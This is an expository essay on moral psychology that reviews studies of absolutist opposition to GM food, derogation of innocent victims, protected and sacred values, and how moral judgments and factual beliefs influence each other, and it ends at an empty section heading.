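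Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the absolutists did care about harm. They doubt that opponents of GM food can say how they would judge it in a world where it was safe and useful, because those opponents do not believe such a world is possible. The survey question therefore has the same problem of disbelief. Most people would also say that child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits, but they oppose it because it harms children.

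Gray and Schein's statistics are less persuasive than this argument. Among the 366 absolutists, perceived risk predicted support for regulation (a coefficient of 0.56), while disgust hardly did (0.08) once the analysis included risk and anger. Perceived risk predicted support less strongly among other people (0.41). The article's title says that harm predicts moral judgment 30 times better than disgust. This figure appears to come from squaring the coefficients, which gives each factor's separate share of the variation only if the factors are unrelated, but people who felt more disgust also perceived more risk. Scott and colleagues rejected both the figure and the claim that their data contained no evidence of absolutism.

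Moral coherence also predicts a strong correlation between perceived risk and opposition. If people first decide that GM food is wrong and then come to believe it is dangerous, the firmest opponents will report the greatest danger. Gray and Schein found that absolutists perceive harm, but they did not find that absolutists' opposition depends on it.

The role of disgust is also in doubt. Other researchers measured disgust as nausea and loss of appetite and found that it played no part in opposition to GM food. In later work, they found that people thinking about GM food mostly felt worry and suspicion. Worry is harder than nausea to separate from a belief in harm, because people usually worry about something they think might happen.

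Absolutist answers are at least as common in Europe. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in France, Germany and the United States. Among opponents, 93% in France and 87% in Germany said the consequences would not change their view. These are still predictions people make about themselves, and Gray and Schein's objection applies to them too. Attempts to change people's minds are more informative. Their 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, reported that opposition responded specifically to arguments against the moral objections. If opponents mainly feared for their health or the environment, reassurance about safety should have worked at least as well, unless they did not believe it.

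## Why people think worse of innocent victims

When an act hurts someone who did nothing to deserve it, their suffering can seem to conflict with their innocence. The psychologist Melvin Lerner proposed that people sometimes resolve this conflict by judging the victim's character more harshly because the victim suffers. Psychologists call this victim derogation.

According to Lerner's just-world theory, people can pursue long-term goals only if they trust that their own conduct affects what happens to them. Seeing someone suffer for no reason threatens that trust, which is hard to keep if conduct matters only for some people. People can restore justice by helping the victim. If they cannot help, they can persuade themselves that the victim deserved to suffer, because of what the victim did or what the victim is like. Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*,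 expected people to look for a misdeed first, since people can avoid misdeeds more easily than they can change their character. On this view, people think worse of a victim's character mainly when they can find no misdeed.

### The student and the shocks

Lerner and Simmons recruited 75 female psychology students and analyzed the answers of 72, excluding three who had heard the experiment's real purpose. The students came in groups of four to ten, supposedly to learn to spot signs of emotion in someone under stress. On a television monitor, they watched another student try to memorize pairs of nonsense syllables and cry out in pain at electric shocks when she made mistakes. She was working for the researchers, the shocks were fake, and the broadcast, presented as live, was a ten-minute tape. The researchers chose a task at which anyone would make mistakes, so that observers could not easily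 blame her for making them.

The observers then rated the victim on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable. They had already rated themselves on the same scales, and each score is the victim's rating minus the observer's own. The conditions differed in what the observers believed about the victim's situation:

| What the observers believed | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| They had voted to pay her instead of shocking her, and the vote had passed | 14 | −5.07 |
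| The shocks were in the past, and she was now fine | 10 | about −11 |
| The experiment was over | 14 | −12.85 |
| They had voted on what should happen to her but did not know the result | 11 | −25.18 |
| She faced another ten minutes of shocks | 14 | −25.78 |
| The experiment was over, and she had agreed to the shocks for the observers' sake | 9 | −34.00 |

Students who expected the victim to receive more shocks rated her about 21 points lower than students who knew she would be paid, a reliable difference. In earlier work with the same scales, students rated even someone who had harmed them no more than 10 points below themselves on average.

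The most direct test of the theory gave a weaker result. Students who expected the suffering to continue rated the victim 13 points lower than students who thought it was over. With only 14 students in each condition, this gap could be due to chance. The students also watched in groups, so the nine in the last row could have come from one or two sessions, where a single remark might have influenced several ratings.

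The score in the last row is the most surprising, because people usually admire self-sacrifice. In that condition, the victim refused to take part until the researcher told her that the observers would otherwise lose their course credit. Just-world theory predicts that observers will find her suffering especially threatening, because a generous person deserves it least.

The students also wrote comments on the experiment before they learned that the shocks were fake. Those who criticized the experiment gave the victim an average score of −5.16, and those who praised it gave her −24.35. Lerner and Simmons concluded that an observer could either admit seeing an injustice or decide that the victim deserved to suffer. Dislike of the victim could also have made students mind the shocks less.

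### A small effect that depends on the setting

*Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 experiments from 1966 to 2016, with 5,947 participants. Each experiment varied how unjust an innocent victim's fate was, for example by having the attacker punished or not. On average, people rated the victim's character 0.15 standard deviations lower when the injustice was greater. This effect is very small. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the one who saw the greater injustice would give the harsher rating only about 54% of the time.

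The true average may be smaller still. If studies that found derogation were moderately more likely to reach the researchers, the corrected effect would be 0.04, and if they were much more likely, the effect would reverse. Dawtry and colleagues doubt that the selection was so one-sided, because 40% of the results did not come from journals and some published studies had found that people rated victims more favorably when the injustice was greater. Correcting instead for a preference for clear results in either direction leaves an effect of 0.11 to 0.13.

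Effects also varied widely around the average. In eight of the experiments, each with at most 86 participants, people watched on a screen as someone appeared to receive electric shocks. All eight found derogation, with effects from 0.53 to 1.69. But Boutilier's thesis *A test of the just world hypothesis* (1975), which is not among the 55, used a similar setup and found no derogation. When the shocks came at random instead of after mistakes, observers sympathized with the victim and blamed the person giving the shocks.

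Dawtry and colleagues asked 60 people to rank nine ways of learning about someone's suffering by how upsetting they would be. Studies that used more upsetting methods tended to find more derogation of the victim. Their statistical model implies an effect of about 0.5 when people watch the suffering live on camera, and almost none when they read a plain written account. Vivid and immediate settings produced more derogation, but presenting the suffering as real did not reliably make a difference. However, many reports did not make clear what participants had been led to believe.

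Older studies, which used the most upsetting methods, also found larger effects. The effects may have shrunk because people have become less willing to disparage victims since the 1960s, or because recent experiments are too tame to threaten anyone's belief in justice. Lerner had argued for the second explanation, as had Hafer and Bègue in *Experimental Research on Just-World Theory* (2005). The 55 studies could not settle which explanation was right, so Dawtry and colleagues ran two new experiments.

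In the first, 561 people either watched real security-camera footage of a robbery or assault or read an accurate description of it. They then rated the victim as a person, outright and compared with themselves. The footage made no difference to the outright ratings. But when people compared the victim with themselves, they were harsher after the footage (6.78) than after the description (6.19), on an 11-point scale where higher scores are worse. The researchers' earlier article, *Derogating Innocent Victims*, had suggested that a comparison lets people express a view they would be ashamed to state openly. Another possibility is that the footage raised people's opinion of themselves, which would change the comparison even if they thought no worse of the victim.

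The second experiment, with 801 people, used only one incident, in which a man got off a scooter, attacked a pedestrian and tried to steal his backpack. The researchers told half of the participants that the victim was a drug dealer. This time, the footage worsened both kinds of rating by about 0.8 points among participants who had no reason to think the victim guilty of anything, but made no reliable difference among those told he was a drug dealer. This fits just-world theory, because a drug dealer's suffering seems less unjust. Another possibility is that something about the victim's appearance or behavior put viewers off, and that it mattered less once they believed he sold drugs.

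These experiments suggest that the switch to written stories accounts for part of the decline, since vividness mattered even among people tested at the same time. They do not rule out that attitudes also changed.

*Role of just-world beliefs, victim identifiability, and the salience of an alternative* (Twardawski, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people react more strongly to an identifiable victim than to an anonymous one when assigning blame. In a pilot experiment with 363 people, identifying information strengthened the link between believing in a just world and blaming the victim when no offender stood out, and weakened it when one did. This pattern did not appear in a second experiment with 1,143 people, though it seems plausible because an offender gives people someone else to blame. In the second experiment, just-world beliefs and the presence of another person still predicted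 blame, but separately.

Related work on poverty has also replicated poorly. Kay and colleagues (2005), in *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, proposed that people can defend the social order by thinking that the poor lack a trait that would explain their poverty, such as intelligence, or by crediting them with virtues unrelated to money. People should do this more when they feel that their society is under threat. Kakimoto, Tsukamura and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication of System‐Threat Paradigm in Japan*, repeated the earlier work in two preregistered experiments, and neither showed the predicted effects. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and so can provide evidence that an effect is absent. The failure doesn't bear directly on Lerner's theory, because a threat to society is very different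 from the sight of a person in pain.

### Justifying the world or justifying oneself

In *Victim derogation in the Lerner paradigm* (1976), Cialdini, Kenrick and Hoerig suggested that Lerner's observers may have been justifying themselves. The students had watched someone in pain without stopping it, in a study that counted toward their course. Earlier experiments had found that people who harm someone may think worse of that person afterwards, apparently to excuse what they did. Observers who feel partly responsible might do the same. The dispute is only about why observers think worse of the victim. Dawtry and colleagues calculated a large effect (0.91) from the 1976 experiment, which had 86 participants.

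Lerner and Simmons had tried to keep observers from feeling responsible for the victim's suffering. The observers had not chosen the shocks, and the setting made it seem inappropriate to interfere. But they had the most to feel guilty about when the victim agreed to suffer so that they could get course credit, and they rated her lowest in that condition. Self-justification explains this result at least as well as a threat to their belief in justice does.

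The vote is better evidence for Lerner's explanation. Of the 11 students who voted without learning the result, 10 had chosen to pay the victim. They had done what they could for her and had little reason to excuse themselves, yet they rated her about as low as students who had no vote.

*Justification and compensation* (1976) complicates both theories. 136 women watched a woman apparently receive shocks and could compensate her either before or after rating her personality. Those who could compensate her first tended to rate her less negatively, which either theory can explain. But those who rated her first were just as willing to help afterwards, even if they had rated her negatively. Their willingness to compensate her is odd if they had really convinced themselves that she deserved the shocks.

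Studying observers who have no part in the harm separates the theories more clearly. In *The Third Experiment*, Lerner (1980) predicted that even innocent and helpless observers would reject a victim more as the injustice grew. In *Reactions to victims under conditions of situational detachment*, Stokols and Schopler had 128 students learn about a victim only by reading a case file. Dawtry and colleagues calculated an effect of 0.46 from this experiment, with students rating the victim more harshly when the harm was more severe. In the Dawtry team's own experiments, the people who watched security footage of attacks had no part in them either. Self-justification is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effects in the shock experiments, where observers saw vivid suffering and had some reason to feel involved in it.

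### Dislike, blame and false belief

When a court frees a man from death row because new evidence proves his innocence, a supporter of the death penalty might find him unpleasant, blame him for having kept bad company, or keep believing that he was the killer. Research on victims often treats these three reactions as one, but only the last is plainly a false belief about what he did.

Disliking a victim is mainly an evaluation of her, so it does not by itself count as a moral judgment shaping a factual belief. Lerner and Simmons did ask observers for some testable predictions, such as how easily the victim would win people's admiration. But every observer watched the same tape and could see that the task was hard, which left little room for false beliefs about her conduct. The best-known evidence that people think worse of innocent victims therefore does little to show whether they get the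 facts of a case wrong.

Blaming a victim, like blaming a wrongdoer, depends partly on facts about what the person caused and could have controlled. Dawtry and colleagues note that a victim's behavior, unlike a victim's character, may help explain the harm. Someone who says a burglary happened partly because the victim left the door unlocked may be right. Blame involves reverse influence only when people change their view of such facts to make the suffering seem deserved. They may do this without sounding harsh. *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* (2019) describes how people attribute a misfortune to causes the victim could have controlled, and expect others not to hear this as blame.

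Two early experiments come closer to showing a change in factual belief. In one that Lerner published in 1965, chance decided which of two workers received a reward. Observers believed that the rewarded worker had done better work, though they did not find him more attractive as a person. They may have relied on the ordinary link between good work and good pay, but a reward given by chance is not evidence of good work.

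In *The just world hypothesis and the attribution of agency to a victim*, Gonzalez, Cordoza and Chapman (1976) told people about an alleged victim of Nazi atrocities, whom most people would be ashamed to dislike. Participants did not dislike him more when his mistreatment was worse, but when it was extreme, they thought he had played a larger part in bringing it about. Just-world theory predicts this kind of change in factual belief when people cannot decently attack a victim's character. But some participants may have been reasoning from the facts, guessing that the Nazis treated defiant prisoners worst, rather than protecting a belief that the world is just.

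The same wish for a just world could affect beliefs about whole societies. Using surveys, experiments and comparisons between countries, John and Bless (2025) report in *Seeing is believing* that people who believe in a just world perceive less inequality. The surveys alone cannot show which belief came first, because seeing little inequality could also lead someone to think the world is fair. *Examining the impact of system threat on evaluation of the poor* describes two online experiments meant to create the wish for a just world by making people feel that their society was under threat. The attempt changed neither their opinion of the poor nor their estimates of how common poverty is.

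## Why people deny that their moral choices carry costs

Keeping a moral commitment often means giving up something else that matters. Money that protects an endangered species cannot also pay for cancer surgery, and a state that abolishes the death penalty gives up any lives that executions might have saved. People with firm commitments sometimes believe they are giving up nothing. This belief is convenient because it spares them a choice between two things they care about.

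Some people ignore the cost of a moral choice because they do not know about it. Others accept that the cost is real but think it makes no difference to what is right. A third group denies it, which means they have seen evidence of the cost, or could easily work it out, and still believe that nobody bears it. The moral commitment distorts a factual belief only in this third group. To tell the groups apart, a researcher can state the cost plainly. People who did not know about it should accept that it exists, people in denial will dispute it, and people who think it irrelevant will agree that it exists and keep their moral view.

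### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say that no benefit could justify cutting down an old-growth forest. Baron and Spranca (*Protected Values*, 1997) call this a protected value, meaning one that a person says may not be traded for anything else, especially money. Protected values make it hard for governments to weigh costs against benefits. If one person in a survey gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite too, whatever everyone else answers.

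Baron and Spranca proposed that protected values, which people refuse to trade for other things, express absolute rules about what people may do rather than concern about outcomes. They predicted that people with a protected value would care little about quantity and think it as bad to destroy a small forest as a large one. These people would also care about their own part in the act, and refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if someone else would buy them and the forest would be no better off. They would see the rule as a moral obligation and feel angry when they had to consider a trade. They would also deny, through wishful thinking, that any trade-off was needed. Across five studies, people who refused to trade tended to show each of these attitudes.

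Lim and Baron looked for the same attitudes in a 1996 survey of 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. The students judged 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. In about 55% of answers, they said nobody should allow the action under any circumstances, which Lim and Baron counted as a protected value. In another 29%, they opposed the action but would allow it for a large enough benefit.

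| Statement about the action | Agreement among those who would allow it for a large enough benefit | Agreement among those with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 50% | 36% |
| It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does it | 51% | 84% |
| People have an obligation to try to stop it | 58% | 83% |
| People who say anyone needs to do it are looking out for themselves | 60% | 85% |

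Stronger opposition alone cannot explain the first row, because the students with protected values felt more strongly about the actions but were less likely to say that more of those actions would be worse.

### How often people deny the trade-off

Lim and Baron treat the last row as an extension of the denial hypothesis. If nobody ever needs to export toxic waste, people who say they need to must have another motive. But the statement in that row measures distrust of opponents, not beliefs about costs. A student could admit that a ban would be expensive and still think its critics are selfish.

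Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, measured denial more directly. They asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to choose between cuts to two programs, such as famine relief in Africa and the protection of endangered species. One of the statements people could endorse was "Choices like this can always be avoided". Thirty-two people faced both choices between two protected values and choices between two ordinary ones. On average, they endorsed the statement for 23% of the first kind and 12% of the second.

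Denial was therefore about twice as common with protected values, but it was still uncommon. Some of those who gave this answer may have been right. A president who wants to keep both programs can usually cut a third program instead, and Baron and Leshner concede that protected values may really conflict less often than other values.

Denial was rarer still when Baron and Leshner asked people why an action was unacceptable. In 38% of cases, people said they could not imagine any situation in which it would be acceptable. In 7%, they said they could imagine large enough benefits but that such situations do not happen in the real world. The second answer is close to denial, though people who have convinced themselves that an action has no benefits might also choose the first.

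Denying the costs of a moral choice could be either a result or a cause of refusing trade-offs. A person who refuses to trade away forests may come to believe that nobody has to cut them down. But someone who already believes this can call forests untouchable without expecting to give up much. In that case, the factual belief would shape the moral judgment (forward influence), and none of these measurements rules this out.

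Jonathan Baron favors reverse influence as an explanation. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (2003), he writes that people who want to impose a moral rule on others usually also believe that the rule has better consequences. Opponents of homosexuality, for instance, have claimed that it increases mental disorders. Baron calls this "belief overkill", a term from the political scientist Robert Jervis. It resembles moral coherence, because each added belief removes a reason for doubt. Baron writes as a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right decision is the one with the best consequences for everyone, so he has more reason than most to regard a refusal to make trade-offs as a mistake.

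### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Philip Tetlock studied similar commitments, which he called sacred values. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members are forbidden to compare it with ordinary goods. This definition gives other people a larger role than Baron and Spranca's does, because the community may punish a member who makes the comparison.

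Tetlock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trade-off. In a routine trade-off, people exchange one ordinary good for another, as when they pay someone to clean their house. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, such as a child's life against money. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

Communities differ in what they consider taboo. In one experiment, student political activists judged proposals to buy and sell votes, human organs or the right to adopt orphans. The liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but the libertarians, of whom there were only 12, hardly minded. The socialists objected more than the others even to routine purchases.

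In the hospital experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a manager who had to decide whether a five-year-old called Johnny would get a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1,000,000 that the hospital could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, there was one liver and another boy needed it just as badly. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought. Readers then rated his decision, and the researchers combined the ratings into a scale of outrage from 1 to 7:

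| Robert's decision | Made quickly | Made after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: spend the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Taboo: save Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Tragic: save the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Tragic: save Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

Readers thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose between two boys, but worse of him for hesitating between Johnny and money, even if he saved Johnny in the end. Thinking worse of him need not involve a factual error. A manager who takes a long time to choose a child over money may have come close to choosing the money, which is a reason to trust him less next time.

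Still, the result suggests why people might deny costs in public. If observers condemn anyone who weighs a life against money, it is safer to say that the choice has no cost. The experiment did not test whether people deny costs for this reason, or whether those who do come to believe what they say.

The line between taboo and tragic trade-offs also depends on how people describe the choice. In the taboo version, the million dollars could pay for better equipment and better doctors, which might save other patients, so Robert could also be choosing between lives. Tetlock and colleagues did not ask readers what they thought the money would achieve. Outraged readers may not have thought of the other patients, may have doubted that the money would help them, or may have believed that the hospital must save the child regardless.

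### Statistics that people refuse to use

Two further experiments, on what Tetlock and colleagues call forbidden base rates, come closer to separating denial from moral refusal. A base rate is how common something is in a group, and people normally use it to make predictions about the group's members. It is forbidden when using it offends a moral or political community.

In the first of these experiments, 199 students read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Each year, fire or break-ins damaged 10% of the houses in three towns and fewer than 1% in the others. Some students also learned that the high-risk towns were 85% Black and the low-risk towns 85% White. The researchers had already used a questionnaire to sort students by their views on race. The students they called racial liberals tended to agree, for example, that Black Americans had recently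 gotten less than they deserved.

Racial liberals who knew that the high-risk towns were mostly Black gave the most support to charging the same price everywhere, averaging 6.6 on a nine-point scale. Moderates who had read the same version came next, at 4.9. Racial liberals supported equal prices less when the high-risk towns were mostly White.

These students were no more likely than other students to deny the facts by saying that the risk figures were wrong, or that equal prices would earn the company more in the long run. But they agreed more strongly that the company should not use the figures even if they were true, and should not charge different prices even if this made more money. They scored 11.4 out of 18 on these moral objections, compared with 8.2 for the other students. They treated the cost as irrelevant rather than denying it, unlike people in the death penalty surveys, whose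 beliefs about costs differed along with their moral views.

This conclusion is limited because the comparison involved only about 40 students, too few to detect a small difference in how much they doubted the figures. The figures also came from a story about imaginary towns, which gave students little reason to dispute them. People might be quicker to question a real statistic about their own city.

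In the other experiment, 330 people played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio, and set a price for a homeowner in a high-risk area. They knew that the company needed $1,000 to make a fair profit there, or $430 if it charged every area the same. Some then learned that the high-risk area was 70% Black and the low-risk area 10% Black. Among those who learned this, 27 of 52 racial liberals lowered their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals lowered their price by $190 on average and the other two groups by $22. Eleven people raised their price, nine of them conservatives.

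Again, nobody had to believe anything false to change the price. A lower price means the company or its other customers must make up the difference, and a person can think this fair. American courts similarly exclude some informative evidence because they care about fair procedure as well as accuracy. A person who refused to use a statistic for moral reasons would make an error if they then concluded that it was false.

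### How absolute are protected values?

People may also say "never" because they have not thought of a case in which they would say "yes". Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". In interviews, they read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as electing a politician who had made racist comments, and then asked them to think of benefits that could justify the actions they had ruled out. The students thought of such benefits for about half of these actions, but they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute objections.

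A later experiment with 63 people had a comparison group. When people tried to think of benefits that would justify certain actions, the share of those actions they ruled out absolutely fell from 48% to 34%. The share hardly changed for actions they had not reconsidered (46% and 47%). People apparently did not look for exceptions unless someone asked them to. In these cases, they refused to trade partly because they had not thought about what they might be giving up, which is closer to ignorance than to denial.

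People also relaxed their absolute claims when the risk was small. In one experiment, 49 people judged whether the government should approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive a wild plant to extinction. Some expressed a protected value, saying the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm at all. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, they approved the wheat in 43% of cases. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it in 8%.

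People with protected values may have treated a one-in-ten-million chance of harm as zero. Baron and Leshner therefore varied the amount of harm as well as its probability in their last experiment, using actions such as clear-cutting a square mile of rainforest. As the number of harmful events rose from 1 to 125, people with protected values accepted fewer actions, as did people without such values. This also conflicts with the idea that quantity does not matter to people with protected values.

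In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) found that whether such people seem insensitive to consequences depends on how researchers ask. They gave 74 students three dilemmas. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half the students stated the largest number of species they would accept losing by opening the dam. The others said whether they would accept losing 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species.

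Bartels and Medin treated willingness to accept larger losses as a sign of sensitivity to quantity, because losing 18 species to save 20 still leaves two more alive. Having more protected values went with accepting smaller losses among students who had to state a number (a correlation of −0.57), but larger losses among those who answered yes or no to a series of numbers (0.38).

Bartels and Medin suggest that asking for a single limit makes people think about whether to harm any fish at all, while a list of numbers implies that some loss is acceptable and makes them think about how many fish they can save. They compare this to an heirloom. Its owner may refuse to sell it at any price, but an owner who does decide to sell may insist on the best price out of the same respect for it. Baron objected that someone who says yes to every number may be ignoring quantity just as much as someone who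 always says no. The reversal is still hard to explain if protected values always make people disregard consequences.

*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) challenges the idea that protected values are mainly bans on harmful acts. In the study's environmental dilemmas, people with protected values more often felt a duty to act. Their choices also stayed the same whether the researchers described the outcomes in positive or negative terms, while the wording swayed people with few protected values. A firm commitment can tempt someone to deny a trade-off, but it can evidently also help them think about it consistently.

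### The human costs of fighting Covid-19

Governments fighting Covid-19 had to make such choices on a large scale, because restrictions that slowed the virus also deprived people of their livelihoods. In *Moralization of Covid-19 health response*, Graso, Chen and Reynolds (2020) proposed that protecting people from the virus had become a moral cause, and that people would therefore accept harmful side effects of those efforts more readily than harm from other sources. In both of their studies, people judged harm more leniently when it came from efforts to protect health, and lower moral outrage statistically accounted for the difference. The difference was larger among liberals and among people more worried about catching the virus.

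Conservatives had their own commitments. According to Chen, quoted by the University of Illinois, very conservative people were less outraged than liberals by arguments against restrictions, but more outraged when a scientist challenged a state's decision to keep businesses open.

People can tolerate a cost without denying it. Someone can know how many people lost their jobs because of COVID-19 restrictions and still think the restrictions were worth it. If people are more outraged by a harm from one source than by the same harm from another, they may have a double standard, but this isn't evidence that they hold a false belief. In a University of Otago statement (2020), Graso warned that people might go further and discount scientific evidence of the human costs of trying to eliminate the virus. That would be denial if they rejected the evidence because it was unwelcome.

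Other research on the pandemic did find that moral judgments went along with mistaken factual beliefs. Science News' *Moral judgments about an activity's COVID-19 risk can lead people astray* (2021) describes two studies in which people rated activities they considered immoral or unreasonable as riskier, even when the activities were no riskier. A bad reason for gathering does not make a virus spread more easily. But people may have assumed that those who gather for bad reasons take fewer precautions, so a fair test has to hold precautions constant.

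## How researchers test which way the influence runs

People who condemn executions also tend to think that executions do harm. A simple model shows why we cannot infer from this correlation which belief came first. Let M be how wrong a person thinks executions are, and F how much harm the person thinks executions do, for example by killing innocent people. Let V be the person's existing values, and E the amount of harm suggested by the evidence they have seen.

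M = aV + bF

F = (1 − c)E + cM

In the first equation, a is the weight of values and b is the strength of forward influence. In the second, c is the strength of reverse influence. A person with c = 0 follows the evidence alone, and the closer c is to 1, the less the evidence counts. Substituting the second equation into the first gives M = aV + b(1 − c)E + bcM, and collecting the terms in M gives:

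M = [aV + b(1 − c)E] / (1 − bc)

The same steps give F = [acV + (1 − c)E] / (1 − bc).

Suppose b is 0.6 and c is 0.5. An extra unit of evidence then raises M by 0.43, compared with 0.6 without reverse influence, because the factual belief now depends partly on the moral judgment and less on the evidence. An extra unit of prior value raises M by 1.43a instead of a, because stronger values make executions seem more harmful, and the greater perceived harm makes them seem more wrong.

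| Direction of influence | Effect of evidence on M | Effect of evidence on F | Effect of values on M | Effect of values on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only (b = 0.6, c = 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 | a | 0 |
| Both (b = 0.6, c = 0.5) | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.43a | 0.71a |
| Reverse only (b = 0, c = 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 | a | 0.50a |

In the last row, evidence does not change moral judgments, but M and F still correlate because values affect both. The correlation can even be the same when the influence runs in opposite directions. If a = 1, and values and evidence vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation is 0.71 both with purely reverse influence of c = 0.5 and with purely forward influence of b = 1.

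Each direction therefore needs its own experiment. To measure forward influence, researchers have to change the evidence without changing values, then divide the change in M by the change in F. In the middle row of the table, 0.43 divided by 0.71 gives b, apart from rounding. To measure reverse influence, they have to change values without changing the evidence, then divide the change in F by the change in M, which gives c. The essays on the morality of capital punishment were an attempt at the second kind of experiment, but they may have reminded readers of wrongful convictions, in which case they changed E as well as V.

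### Reminding people of their values

Barron and colleagues tested whether moral judgments influence factual beliefs without trying to change anyone's values. In January 2020 they recruited a sample of Americans that matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. Their main comparison involved 760 people and six topics: migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. One group, chosen at random, rated a moral statement on each topic before rating how likely a related factual statement was to be true. The other group rated only the factual statements. For same-sex marriage, the moral statement was that gay couples should have the same rights as heterosexual couples, and the factual one was that societies where same-sex marriage is legal are happier.

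Overall, the moral questions did not significantly change how people rated the factual statements (p = 0.09). But the researchers had also planned to compare the political left with the right, and they coded the ratings so that higher numbers supported values usually found on the left. Among people who had not seen the moral questions, the left scored 0.27 points higher than the right on a five-point scale. Among people who had seen them, the gap was 0.47 points, about three-quarters larger. The two sides had moved in opposite directions, so the overall distribution hardly changed.

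The increase is unlikely to be chance, but the standard error implies that it could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.34. Barron and colleagues do not mention adjusting the standard error to account for each person giving six ratings. More of the change came from the right, whose ratings fell by 0.12, than from the left, whose ratings rose by less than 0.08. The rise on the left could be chance, so the evidence that the gap widened is stronger than the evidence that both sides shifted. The gap between people who had voted for Clinton and for Trump in 2016 roughly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.62.

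It is harder to say whether values or party loyalty caused this. A question about gay couples' rights reminds people of what they think is right, but also of a dispute between two parties, and it may just bring one side's arguments to mind. Barron and colleagues lean toward conformity because people's beliefs moved toward their own side's average, while extreme beliefs did not become clearly more common overall. But moral coherence would also move the two sides' beliefs apart if their values differ, so this pattern is only weak evidence for conformity.

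The experiment could not show whether values or party loyalty drove the change. The comparison group never rated the moral statements, so the researchers could sort everyone by politics but not by their view on each topic. A better test would ask everyone about their values and then, weeks later, remind only half of them of their answers. The most informative people would be those who disagree with their own side, such as conservatives who support same-sex marriage. A reminder should make these conservatives more inclined to think that legal same-sex marriage goes with happier societies if values drive the change, and less inclined if party loyalty does.

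A reminder also does not change V in the model. It probably raises c for a few minutes by making people give more weight to values they already hold. The experiment therefore suggests that reverse influence exists, but it cannot show how strong it usually is. Barron and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound because the reminder was weak and they did not study slower processes such as selective memory. Treating it as a lower bound is reasonable only if the reminder worked through values.

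### When facts change moral judgments

The influence of factual beliefs on moral judgments is easier to test than the reverse, because researchers can tell people different facts. For *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 700 Americans about health. People who thought that poor health hurts others were more likely to see health as a moral issue (a coefficient of 0.50). Beliefs about harm to oneself or to society did not reliably predict this view. In a second survey, perceived harm to others was linked to moralization for seven of eight specific issues, including smoking, weight gain and flu shots. These correlations could reflect influence in either direction, so the researchers then ran two experiments in which they told people different facts.

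In the first study, 196 people read about Jordan, who went to a crowded festival while ill. A doctor had told Jordan either that the illness was extremely contagious or that it posed no risk to others. Jordan also either looked healthy or was covered in boils and rashes. People saw the behavior as much more of a moral issue when the illness was contagious. Contagiousness accounted for about a third of the variation in their ratings, while the boils made no reliable difference. In the contagious version, Jordan knew about the danger, so readers may have been responding to recklessness as well as harm. Either way, a fact about the case changed their moral judgment.

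The second experiment used a behavior that hardly anyone sees as a moral matter. After reading that Jordan had started or stopped taking a sleep aid, 282 people rated how much they saw sleep aids as a moral issue. They then read that choices like Jordan's either caused or prevented 2,000 traffic deaths a year. The average rating rose from 1.49 to 1.70 on a five-point scale. Some of this small rise may have come from asking people about morality twice, since every second text described a harm or a benefit and there was no neutral version for comparison. But people also judged Jordan's choice morally worse when it caused deaths and better when it prevented them, and repeating the question cannot explain these opposite shifts.

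These experiments are good evidence that b is above zero when people have little moral stake in the subject and accept the facts they read. They are weaker evidence about executions, because supporters and opponents already have strong values that could lead them to reject unwelcome facts. In the model, that would mean a higher c, so evidence would have less effect on moral judgment even if b stayed the same.

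Following the same people for years could show which belief changes first in real disputes. Pratt and colleagues note that very few studies have followed moralization over time. Research on climate change offers some related evidence, although it concerns political views more than moral judgments. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe a study by Feldman and colleagues in which people who were certain that global warming was happening later chose less conservative media. Their beliefs therefore affected the evidence they later saw, an influence that the two equations leave out.

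The order of events can also mislead researchers. Palm and colleagues reported that between 2010 and 2014, Democrats came to support more action on climate change while Republicans came to support less, and they called this strong evidence of motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath reply that party leaders were moving apart too, and that voters may have followed the leaders they trusted. A study of moral judgments and factual beliefs would face the same problem. If a trusted politician changed people's view of the facts in March and their moral view in June, the factual belief would seem to have caused the moral one.

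### Could biased-looking reasoning be rational?

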